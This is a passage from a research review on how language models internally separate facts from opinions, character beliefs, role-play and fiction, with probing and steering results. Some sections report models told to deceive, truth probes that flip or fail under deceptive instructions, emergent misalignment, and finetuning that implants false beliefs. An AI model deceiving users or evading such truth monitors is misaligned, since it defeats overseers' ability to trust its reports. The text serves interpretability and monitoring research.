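Some early evidence on attributed opinion came from a critique of contrast-consistent search, the method that looks for truth without labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, first proved that the method's loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a dog, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

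L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the lowest possible. What the method finds in practice therefore depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

Researchers gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, a set of film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, probes trained on its internal activations classified the reviews well. The researchers then added to each prompt the opinion of Alice, described as an expert with whom everyone agrees, choosing at random between "Alice thinks it is positive" and "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment poorly. A smaller model finetuned to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

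In a subtler version, the model had to name the topic of a text. The prompt contained examples in which Alice named most topics correctly but gave wrong answers when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers then tested the probes on a new text that Alice had not yet answered. When the text was about a company, almost half of the probes found by contrast-consistent search predicted the answer Alice would give, and the rest predicted the correct one. These probes differed only in their random starting values.

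These results are evidence against the method, but not against the idea that models represent opinions and facts separately. In a plot of Chinchilla's activations for the film reviews, the points grouped mainly by Alice's opinion but also, within those groups, by the review's sentiment. A logistic regression trained on the correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the model still represented the correct answer when Alice's opinion differed from it.

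It is less certain that the model represented the opinion as Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt. This does not explain the results for the company texts, where Alice had not yet answered. The film experiment also provides little evidence about whether the model distinguishes opinion from fact, because the "correct" answer was the reviewer's own opinion of the film.

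Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, compared a character's belief with the facts of a story. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether the character would believe it.

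The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the many parallel units that make up a model's attention mechanism. In Mistral-7B, many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 percent accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes evidence that such representations become more reliable in larger models and in those finetuned to follow instructions.

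Zhu and colleagues also steered the models toward the state in which the character believes something false. The table shows how often the models then answered questions about the character's belief correctly.

| Model | Character's belief is false | Character's belief is true | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
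| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Steering Mistral in a random direction left its accuracy on false beliefs at 33 percent. The last column matters most, because a model that always gave the outdated answer would do well on false beliefs and badly on true ones. That bias alone cannot explain Mistral's improvement, but it may explain DeepSeek's.

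Language models may answer questions about a character's beliefs using a mechanism that has little to do with minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared three situations in which a stored version of something differs from its present state. In the first, a character has not seen a food truck move. In the second, a photograph shows the truck where it used to be. In the third, a Python program has copied a list before changing the original. The researchers replaced the output of each attention head in Qwen2.5-14B with its output on a matched prompt, such as one in which the character does see the truck move, and measured how much the answer shifted.

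Mostly the same heads mattered in all three tasks. Across heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code. Steering with a direction taken from the photograph prompts changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than steering with a direction taken from the belief prompts did. Qwen thus seems to detect that a version is out of date, whether that version is a person's belief or a photograph. Sahin and colleagues did not show that this signal is the same as a truth direction.

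Where a truck is parked is also a matter of fact, so the stories don't test whether a model can recognize disagreements that have no right answer. They do test whether it can keep two versions of the world separate, which it would need to do to handle opinions. Even if a model tracks a belief internally, it may not acknowledge that belief in its answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found that how well models confirm what a user believes varies greatly with the verb the user uses.

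### Political perspective

Politics offers an outside measure of where people stand, which is rare in research on opinion. Political scientists use lawmakers' votes to score them from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the scores of the 552 lawmakers of the 2019–2021 US Congress, counting the president. They asked three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement as each lawmaker, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes on them to predict the scores.

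For lawmakers outside the training data, the average prediction of the 32 best attention heads had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with the real scores, depending on the model. With shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15. Much of the correlation with the real scores could come from party membership alone. If Congress had two equally large parties that did not overlap in ideology, a probe that separated the parties but ordered members at random within each would achieve a correlation of 0.75. The real probes did better, so they probably also captured some differences within each party.

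The same probes, without further training, predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had probably learned more than how to recover memorised scores for individual politicians. Kim and colleagues also applied a probe to each word of an essay on immigration that Mistral had written. The reading was liberal where the essay gave supporters' arguments and conservative where it gave opponents' arguments. In this essay, the probe seems to have tracked which side's arguments the model was presenting, not any view of its own.

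Steering along these directions changed the slant of what the models wrote. The researchers generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues, varying the direction and strength of steering and the number of attention heads steered. When they steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between the steering and the slant of the essays was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. GPT-4o rated the slant, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters on a sample of essays.

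This is some of the strongest evidence that a model represents viewpoints, and the design would largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of accuracy, uniformity and use. But the probes place a text on a scale from left to right, and a liberal politician's factual claims may fall on the same side as that politician's opinions. Hu, Yang and colleagues add in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix separate concepts together.

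Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, address the contrast between fact and opinion more directly by testing whether a political viewpoint changes what a truth probe detects. They trained their probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, without assigning the model a role. They then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the unchanged probes to new statements. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeated the analyses on seven other open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

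The probes remained accurate on uncontroversial statements in either role, although the accuracy of one of the three kinds of probe fell from 97 to 88 percent when the model was playing a conservative. For disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse, the median probability of truth from a logistic regression was 86 percent without a role, 98 percent in the liberal role, and well below 50 percent in the conservative role. Probes for morally acceptable actions showed the same pattern, rating actions that conservatives tend to endorse as probably unacceptable when the model was playing a liberal and probably acceptable when it was playing a conservative.

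A viewpoint therefore changes the probes' readings far more for disputed claims than for undisputed ones, as one would expect if the model had learned which claims divide people. But not all disputed claims are opinions. The list included the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election, which evidence can settle. Kozlowski and colleagues also read the activations just before the model replied, so the probes may have detected the answer the role called for. Von Klinski and colleagues had found this confusion in other truth probes.

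### Kinds of document

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations reveal what kind of text it is reading. They used Mistral-7B and two collections of text. For one, they had a version of Mistral write texts in response to 669 prompts. GPT-4 then divided the texts into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people removed chunks with wrong labels. The other was an existing collection of web pages, which they grouped into eight registers, or kinds of writing:

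| Register | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| News report | 6,992 |
| Informational | 5,917 |
| Opinion | 4,594 |
| Sports report | 1,975 |
| Personal blog | 1,849 |
| Persuasion | 950 |
| Discussion | 832 |
| Instructional | 214 |

The researchers ran each text through Mistral, averaged the activations over all its tokens, and trained several standard classifiers on 80 percent of the texts. On the remaining 20 percent, the best classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.98 for the five text types and 0.71 for the eight registers. Classifiers generally did better on deeper layers. The 0.98 score does not directly measure how well opinion can be detected, because opinion was not one of the five types. Those texts were also easier to classify, since the types differ more and a model wrote each text to fit a requested type.

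As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of Mistral with random parameters. The probes did consistently worse on this copy, so training must have made the type of text easier to identify from the activations. They conclude that their probes do not rely on spurious correlations, but the control cannot rule these out. A trained network also represents vocabulary and subject matter better than a random one, and a probe could recognise a sports report because it is about football. A text-only classifier like Garg's would show how much of the probes' score could come from vocabulary alone.

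The average also doesn't show how well the probe recognised opinion. Macro F1 gives all eight registers equal weight, so with an overall score of 0.71, opinion would have scored only 0.43 if the other seven had scored 0.75 each, but 0.99 if they had scored 0.67 each. Mistaking an opinion piece for a news report would be a failure to distinguish opinion from fact, while mistaking it for a persuasive text or a personal blog would matter little for that distinction.

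The evidence here that models recognise opinion documents comes from one model, Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, and one control. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also did not alter the model's activations, so their results do not show whether Mistral uses information about opinion when it writes. Researchers have put truth probes through many more tests, and many of those probes failed at least one.

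Even a perfect probe for editorials would not show how the model treats the claims inside them. Suppose an editorial says that a city's new bridge cost 40 million dollars and was a waste of money. A careful reader treats the cost as a claim to check and the waste as the author's judgement. A model might recognise the editorial and continue it in the right style, yet later tell a user as fact that the bridge was a waste of money. It might also dismiss the cost as opinion. The probe would give the same result in every case. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by putting the same sentences in an editorial and in a news report, then comparing what the model later asserts in its own voice. Kozlowski and colleagues showed that context can change how a model represents disputed claims, but they varied the role the model played, not the kind of document it read.

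## Changing the context or the activations

Most of the probes described so far classify single statements with little or no preceding text. In deployment, a statement usually follows a conversation, a document or a set of instructions, any of which may contradict what the model learned in training. This preceding text should hardly affect a probe's output for well-known facts if the truth direction tracks what is true in the real world, but a novel or a persuasive user could change the output if the direction tracks what is true according to the text.

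### Truth in the world and truth in the text

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in the story but not in the real world, so fiction can be used to test whether a probe detects only real-world truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained and tested probes on several kinds of statement in Llama-3.3-70B, including about 1,200 statements about fictional worlds, half of them correct. Probes trained on real-world facts also ranked correct statements about fiction above incorrect ones, and probes trained on fiction worked on real-world facts. A direction that tracked only real-world truth would have no basis for ranking the fictional statements, since none of them describes the real world. Familiar associations, such as the one between Frodo and the ring, may explain part of the result.

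A truth probe is therefore a poor detector of fiction. But the model encodes truth somewhat differently in fiction than in other kinds of statement. After the researchers removed the directions that different kinds of statement share, they still found directions that predicted truth well within fiction but were nearly useless elsewhere.

In those statements, the names alone show which world is meant. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, were the first to test systematically how premises, given as separate sentences before a statement, shift a truth probe's output. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo 7B, with and without instruction tuning. Some of their prompts posed a school science question, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt then gave relevant premises,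 such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", each labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and an answer.

The researchers measured the effect of the premises as

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

where p(h) is the probability of truth that the probe gives to an answer by itself, and p(h; q⁺) is the probability it gives after premises labelled correct. The table shows the averages for a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B. It had learned from questions without premises, and without premises it gave the answers an average probability of 0.50.

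| Label on the premises | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Labelling the premises "incorrect" removed most of their effect, even though they state real facts. The label would have made no difference if the model had relied on its own knowledge of geography, so the reading depended heavily on what the text asserted. In the later layers, the version of OLMo finetuned to follow instructions depended on the label even more.

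However, some of this sensitivity to context had nothing to do with meaning. Schouten and colleagues also replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences. Neither should affect whether New York's shortest day falls in December, but on average they shifted this probe's output 1.04 and 0.90 times as far as the relevant premises did. For a probe trained on questions with premises, the figures were 0.52 and 0.58. A shift in a probe's output after new text is therefore weak evidence that the model has revised its judgement, unless the experimenter also shows that irrelevant text has a smaller effect.

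Models can also register that a claim is false when the prompt presents it as fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* put false claims in the prompt of an unmodified Qwen3-8B and examined its middle layers with a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activations are pushing the model toward. Words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" were much more prominent than when the prompt contained no claim. The model was processing answers that agreed with the false claim, which a finetuned copy had written because the original model would not have. The results were similar when it processed only the prompt. Qwen had evidently registered a conflict with something it had learned.

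### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues studied longer and more natural contexts, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one to make the opposite answer correct, so that a probe could not succeed by treating "yes" as true. They checked the questions by hand. Some were general, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

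The researchers gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. This let them see how the model represented even the answer it would not have chosen. They trained a logistic regression on 90 percent of the general questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones and kept the rest for testing.

To summarise how well the two kinds of answer separate, they calculated a margin:

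margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the regression's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one. If "No" scored 3 on the question about sound in space and "Yes" scored −2, the question would add 5 to the margin; swapping the scores would subtract 5. A negative total means the probe tends to rank the non-factual answers higher.

Before testing real conversations, Lampinen and colleagues tried a short prompt in which a user declares opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model, whose replies are scripted, agrees and gives two examples, affirming that the Earth is larger than the sun and denying that the Fortune 500 are American companies. A probe trained without this prompt separated the answers cleanly at first, but by the end of the exchange it had reversed, with a negative margin on new science questions.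 A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. The prompt had the same effect on a second model, Qwen3 14B, although the results were noisier.

It is implausible that three short exchanges convinced Gemma that sound travels through a vacuum. The first probe had probably learned to detect the expected answer, like the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. According to the summary in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probe predictions matched the instructed output rather than the truth under deceptive instructions.

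Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, always labelled by their real answers. A direction that fits this data has to classify answers the same way even when the prompt inverts the model's behaviour. They used this direction for all their later probing experiments.

### Conversations that reverse the signal

The first conversation, taken from an earlier publication, is about whether the model is conscious. In the second, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually presents itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as if it had and tested its representations of the questions after each exchange.

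In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly stable for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic. For example, at the start of the consciousness conversation, the probe ranked a denial that the model has subjective experiences as more factual than the claim that it does. By the end, it ranked the claim higher. The researchers saw much the same change when they held a similar conversation with Gemma itself, so the change does not depend on who wrote the model's lines.

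Gemma's own answers changed as well. The table shows how often it answered each set of questions correctly.

| Questions | No context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
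| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation provides clearer evidence than the one about consciousness. Whether a language model is conscious is disputed, so which answers count as "correct" depends on the researchers' view. They chose the chakras conversation partly because its answers were less ambiguous. The fall in accuracy on identity questions after that conversation also makes sense, because the model had just presented itself as a god, which differs from how it usually describes itself.

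Another script had two copies of a language model argue about whether they were conscious. After a few exchanges, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was taking. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user tells the model it is being evaluated and asks it to review its answers, and the model's scripted reply criticises them. This moved the margin on chakras considerably back toward the correct answers, though it was still negative.

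Stories changed the representations much less than the conversations did. In these prompts, a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model provides one. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed the representations. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the model under test, caused a somewhat larger shift.

This is suggestive evidence that an epistemic frame matters, because the second story has the same subject as the consciousness conversation. But the model also speaks for itself in the conversation and repeatedly commits to a position, whereas in the story it only narrates. With just two stories, the experiment cannot separate the effect of explicitly labeling the text as fiction from the effect of the model making no first-person claims. Presenting the same text once as a story and once as a news report would have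 isolated the effect of the label.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed in a similar way to the largest version, but somewhat less. The 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, possibly because it is worse at following a long conversation. These results give no reason to expect larger models to be more stable, but they come from only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. Qwen3 14B could not be used to check the results on the longer conversations because it answered only 52 percent of the consciousness questions correctly even without any context.

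### Changed beliefs or a changed role

The reversal could mean that the conversation changed what the model takes to be true. Its answers changed along with its activations, and the probe had already held up under one prompt that inverts answers. Someone talked into believing in chakras would presumably show the same pattern, changing their views on chakras but not on sound.

Lampinen and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which the model represents what is true for the role it is playing. In 2023, Murray Shanahan, one of the team, had proposed with two other researchers that chatbots are best understood as playing characters. The argument between two copies fits this account well, because the apparent changes of belief reversed whenever the other side spoke and so were probably not real changes of belief. The effect of scripts that Gemma never wrote also fits, as does the partial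 recovery once the model took the part of a critic. The stories may have had so little effect because they gave the model no role except that of an author.

The role-play account does not settle whether the model still represents what is true in the real world while it plays a character. The probe read activations at the model's "Yes" or "No", so it may have detected which answer suits the character. Including opposite day in the training data removes one version of that confusion, but a model might handle an explicit instruction to invert its answers differently from playing a character who sincerely believes in chakras.

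Jayabahu found a case in which the choice of probe alone created an apparent reversal. In the game with a secret value, Llama-3.1-8B received 14 differently worded instructions to deceive the rival. Jayabahu trained a new probe for each wording on the model's truthful answers to the ally. In conversations with the rival, these probes' AUROC for the true value ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe, trained on a fifteenth wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both had classified the truthful answers perfectly. The activations still encoded the true value, although the model only had to retain it from the prompt.

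Training probes on more varied situations also helps with world knowledge. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, close to chance, both when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and when the model changed a correct answer to please the user. A probe trained on all these situations performed well in each. If a probe trained on many role-played conversations also recovered the real answers about chakras, that would be good evidence that Gemma had represented them throughout.

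*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested the two explanations more directly, using 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, in Llama 3.3 70B. The model processed false claims that each character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous ether transmits light. A prompt was enough to make the model identify as the character in every test. The prompt changed what the model said but had little effect on how a truth probe scored the claims. It did have some effect, since for all 15 characters, claims that the character would have believed still scored higher than other falsehoods on the same topics.

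The study also trained models to play these characters and compared them with a model that showed broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training on bad medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After each model asserted a claim, they also challenged it by telling it that many experts disagree.

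| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Claims tested | Rise in truth score | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | Historical beliefs | 0.05 | 14% |
| More intensive character training | Historical beliefs | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful falsehoods | 0.28 | 56% |

The score for emergent misalignment covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, while the last column covers a wider range of claims. After light character training, the model often withdrew a claim while staying in character, as an actor might. The other two models held on to their claims more firmly and their truth scores moved further, so the role-play account fits them less well. Even in those two models, the average harmful falsehood moved less than a third of the distance between false and true.

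It is unclear why a prompt barely changed the probe's output in Llama when a conversation reversed it in Gemma. The Llama study read activations at the end of a statement in the user's message, before the model had answered, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own answer. This difference cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because the Llama results changed little when the researchers placed the statement in the model's turn. A long conversation may also establish a role more firmly than a description of Darwin does.

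### Steering along a truth direction

These experiments changed the text and recorded what happened inside the model. Steering changes the model's activations and records the effect on its output, so it can test Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use.

Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2 models a false Spanish translation labelled "FALSE", a correct one labelled "TRUE", and then a new statement for the model to label. They added a truth direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted it at the end of each true one. They had scaled the direction so that, as far as the probe was concerned, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For false statements, they measured the effect as

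NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

PD is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". PD⁺ is its value for true statements, PD⁻ for false statements, and PD⁻* for false statements after steering. A result of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that it raised the PD of false statements to that of true ones. For example, if PD is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and steering raises the latter to 0.56, the result is 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. The formula for steering true statements swaps the plus and minus superscripts.

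| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Statements about cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

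A direction learned from statements about cities could almost completely reverse the model's true-or-false output on Spanish vocabulary, which a signal specific to geography would not do. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction changed the output far more than the logistic regression direction, although the two were similarly accurate at detecting truth. Accuracy in detecting truth is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a direction affects the output.

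The direction in the last row also changed many verdicts, even though Marks and Tegmark learned it from nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. They point out that truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in these Spanish statements, so pushing toward "likely" may have had much the same effect as pushing toward "true". They could not explain why the direction worked so well when the probe built from it was poor at detecting truth in general. The task also asked the model for a verdict on truth, and changing that verdict is a weaker demonstration of use than Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, in which altering one belief changes a recommendation that depends on it.

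Schouten and colleagues came closer to that example. They pushed Llama 2 13B's representations of the premises of science questions toward falsity, then measured whether answers that depended on those premises moved along the same direction. Right answers became less probable and wrong answers more probable, as expected if the model reasons from the premises it represents as true. But the largest change was only about ten percentage points, and the researchers measured it with a probe rather than in the model's written answers.

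Steering has had even smaller effects on factual questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* took 1,024 questions with known answers and measured the ratio of the probability Llama 8B gave the right answer to the probability it gave a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average (0.05 in log terms). Steering along the direction that detected truth across all domains lowered it by about 7 percent (0.07 in log terms). The researchers suspect that this direction mixes factual truth with signals related to flattering the user. A probe built from it could be a good monitor even if the direction can't be used to make the model more accurate.

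Lampinen and colleagues found that the effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. They had read their original factuality direction after the answer was complete, so steering along it could not change the answer. They therefore found another direction, just before the answer, that predicts whether it should be "yes". With no conversation in the prompt, pushing along this direction made Gemma say "yes" more often, as expected. After the chakras conversation, the same push made Gemma say "no" more often to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its normal effect. An intervention that works in tests on short prompts could therefore have the opposite effect in a longer conversation.

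### Recognising invented names without acting on it

A chatbot that recognises an invented name should decline to give facts about it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) examined how far Gemma 2 2B does this. They asked it 50 questions about invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is, and 50 matching questions about real ones, then tried six ways of telling the two groups apart using the model's internals.

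| Readout | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from layer 5 onward | AUROC 1.000 |
| One attention head | Output of a single head in layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Predictive uncertainty | How evenly the model spreads probability over its five likeliest next tokens, read at layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |
| One neuron | Activity of a single unit in layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
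| Sparse autoencoder feature | One component from a tool that splits activations into simpler parts | Active for 88% of invented and 0% of real entities |
| Embedding length | Length of the name's vector before the first layer | 83% accuracy |

The last readout, taken before the model had done any processing, separated most of the names, which shows how easy the task was. The attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones (AUROC 0.993), so it seems to track familiarity at least as much as existence.

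Despite these signals, Gemma made up answers to about 70 percent of such questions. Adding the difference between average activations for invented and real entities made the model invent more answers, even though this difference separated the two groups perfectly. Amplifying the sparse autoencoder feature up to 50 times did not increase refusals, and switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the groups did not change the model's behaviour. Only directions taken from the model's output vocabulary helped. One of these, which favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", cut made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent and caused no refusals on questions about real entities.

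Galeone and colleagues explain the failure by comparing this detection direction with one that promotes refusal. The two were about 83 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.12. The similarity was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four finetuned models they measured, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. They also found that just before answering, Gemma assigned a probability of about 99 percent to beginning with part of the name, "Nor" for Norlandia. Removing the detection signal left that probability essentially unchanged.

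The angle alone does not predict what a model will do. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle but refused every question about an invented entity while answering those about real ones. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that some signal distinguishing the two must therefore reach its output, even if the directions they measured do not carry it. The angle also depends on which words they chose to define each direction. For example, they counted "I" both as a cautious opening and as a sign of refusal.

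They then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees toward refusal and tried it on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. But the test compared this steering only with no steering. On an earlier set of 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction had produced 85 percent refusals and the rotated one 90 percent, a difference of one question, so the rotation may have contributed little.

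Other attempts to steer with detection directions have had mixed results. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along directions that detect hallucination corrected none of the outputs in models of several designs and sizes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found sparse autoencoder features for known and unknown entities that did affect Gemma 2 2B, which Galeone and colleagues failed to steer with such a feature. Strengthening the feature for unknown entities produced nearly 100 percent refusals, even for a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the feature for known entities made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. Failing to steer a model with one feature therefore does not show that the model lacks a usable signal.

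The clearest positive result comes from a newer and larger model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Gemma-4-12B about Polish people and places while steering it along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known entities from 24 to 100 percent, and steering toward "familiar" lowered the rate for unknown ones from 73 percent to zero. The signal also helped explain Gemma's normal behaviour, since the few well-known athletes it refused to answer questions about were mostly those whose names registered as less familiar in its activations.

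These experiments all concern familiarity, and refusal would be a poor test for known fiction, since a model should answer questions about Hogwarts. They do show that a model can have an internal signal without acting on it. Brzezinka's probes separated real from invented names in all four model families tested, but only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, refused without steering. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers about obscure Polish people and places, although its activations distinguished real names from invented ones before it began to write.

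## Training on documents marked as false or fictional

The learning claim predicts a similar gap between recognition and use during training. A model may recognise that a document is fiction, or be told in the first line that it is false, and still treat its contents as fact afterwards. To test this, researchers finetune a model on statements whose reliability they control, then ask it about their content.

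### A reliable source and an unreliable one

An early experiment counts against the learning claim. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) finetuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training examples were questions with answers, such as what xyz did ("Queen"), and others were definitions linking a string to the person it replaced. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which represented two sources.

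In the first stage, one tag marked reliable definitions, which always agreed with the questions and answers, and the other marked unreliable ones, which never did. If an unreliable definition identified "abc" as Socrates, for example, the answers about abc did not fit Socrates. The second stage contained only definitions, with new strings and new people, so nothing in it showed which tag to trust. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had the reliable tag.

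Because the tags were random, the model must have learned during the first stage to treat them differently. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit meta-learning, since the model learned how much to learn from each source without being trained to. The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

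The effect also depended on how well the tag predicted whether a definition was right. When both sources were right half the time, the tag made no difference. When one source was right 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, the model relied more on the more accurate source's few wrong definitions than on the other source's few right ones.

Two results make it hard to describe this as trust. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those from the reliable source. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages into one. The effect also appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, whereas someone who trusts a source would learn as much from "Cleopatra is xyz" as from "xyz is Cleopatra".

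### How a tag can affect learning

It may seem odd that a model can learn two sentences equally well but use only one of them. Gradients help to explain this. The gradient of a training example shows, for every parameter, how a small change would affect the loss on that example, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. If g(D) is the gradient for a definition and g(Q) the gradient for a question about the same string, a small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

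ΔL(Q) ≈ − η g(D) · g(Q)

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the loss on the question falls by 0.05, so learning the definition also improves the answer. If the similarity is 0, the model gets better at predicting the definition but not at answering the question.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this similarity for definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on, and found it was higher for definitions from the reliable source. They suspect that training on small batches tends to align gradients in this way. The effect weakened as they made the batches larger and nearly vanished when one batch held the whole dataset. However, the model's answers also became worse overall, so this is weak evidence for their explanation.

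The model apparently learned less from the unreliable source's definitions and kept no accessible record that they came from that source. If it had instead stored both sources' definitions and retrieved only the reliable source's when answering, a probe on its activations during a question might have revealed which source had defined the string. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than guessing.

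### Implanting a false claim

These definitions were a few words long, and the tags had no meaning outside the experiment. Synthetic document finetuning is closer to ordinary training on text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers finetuned Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

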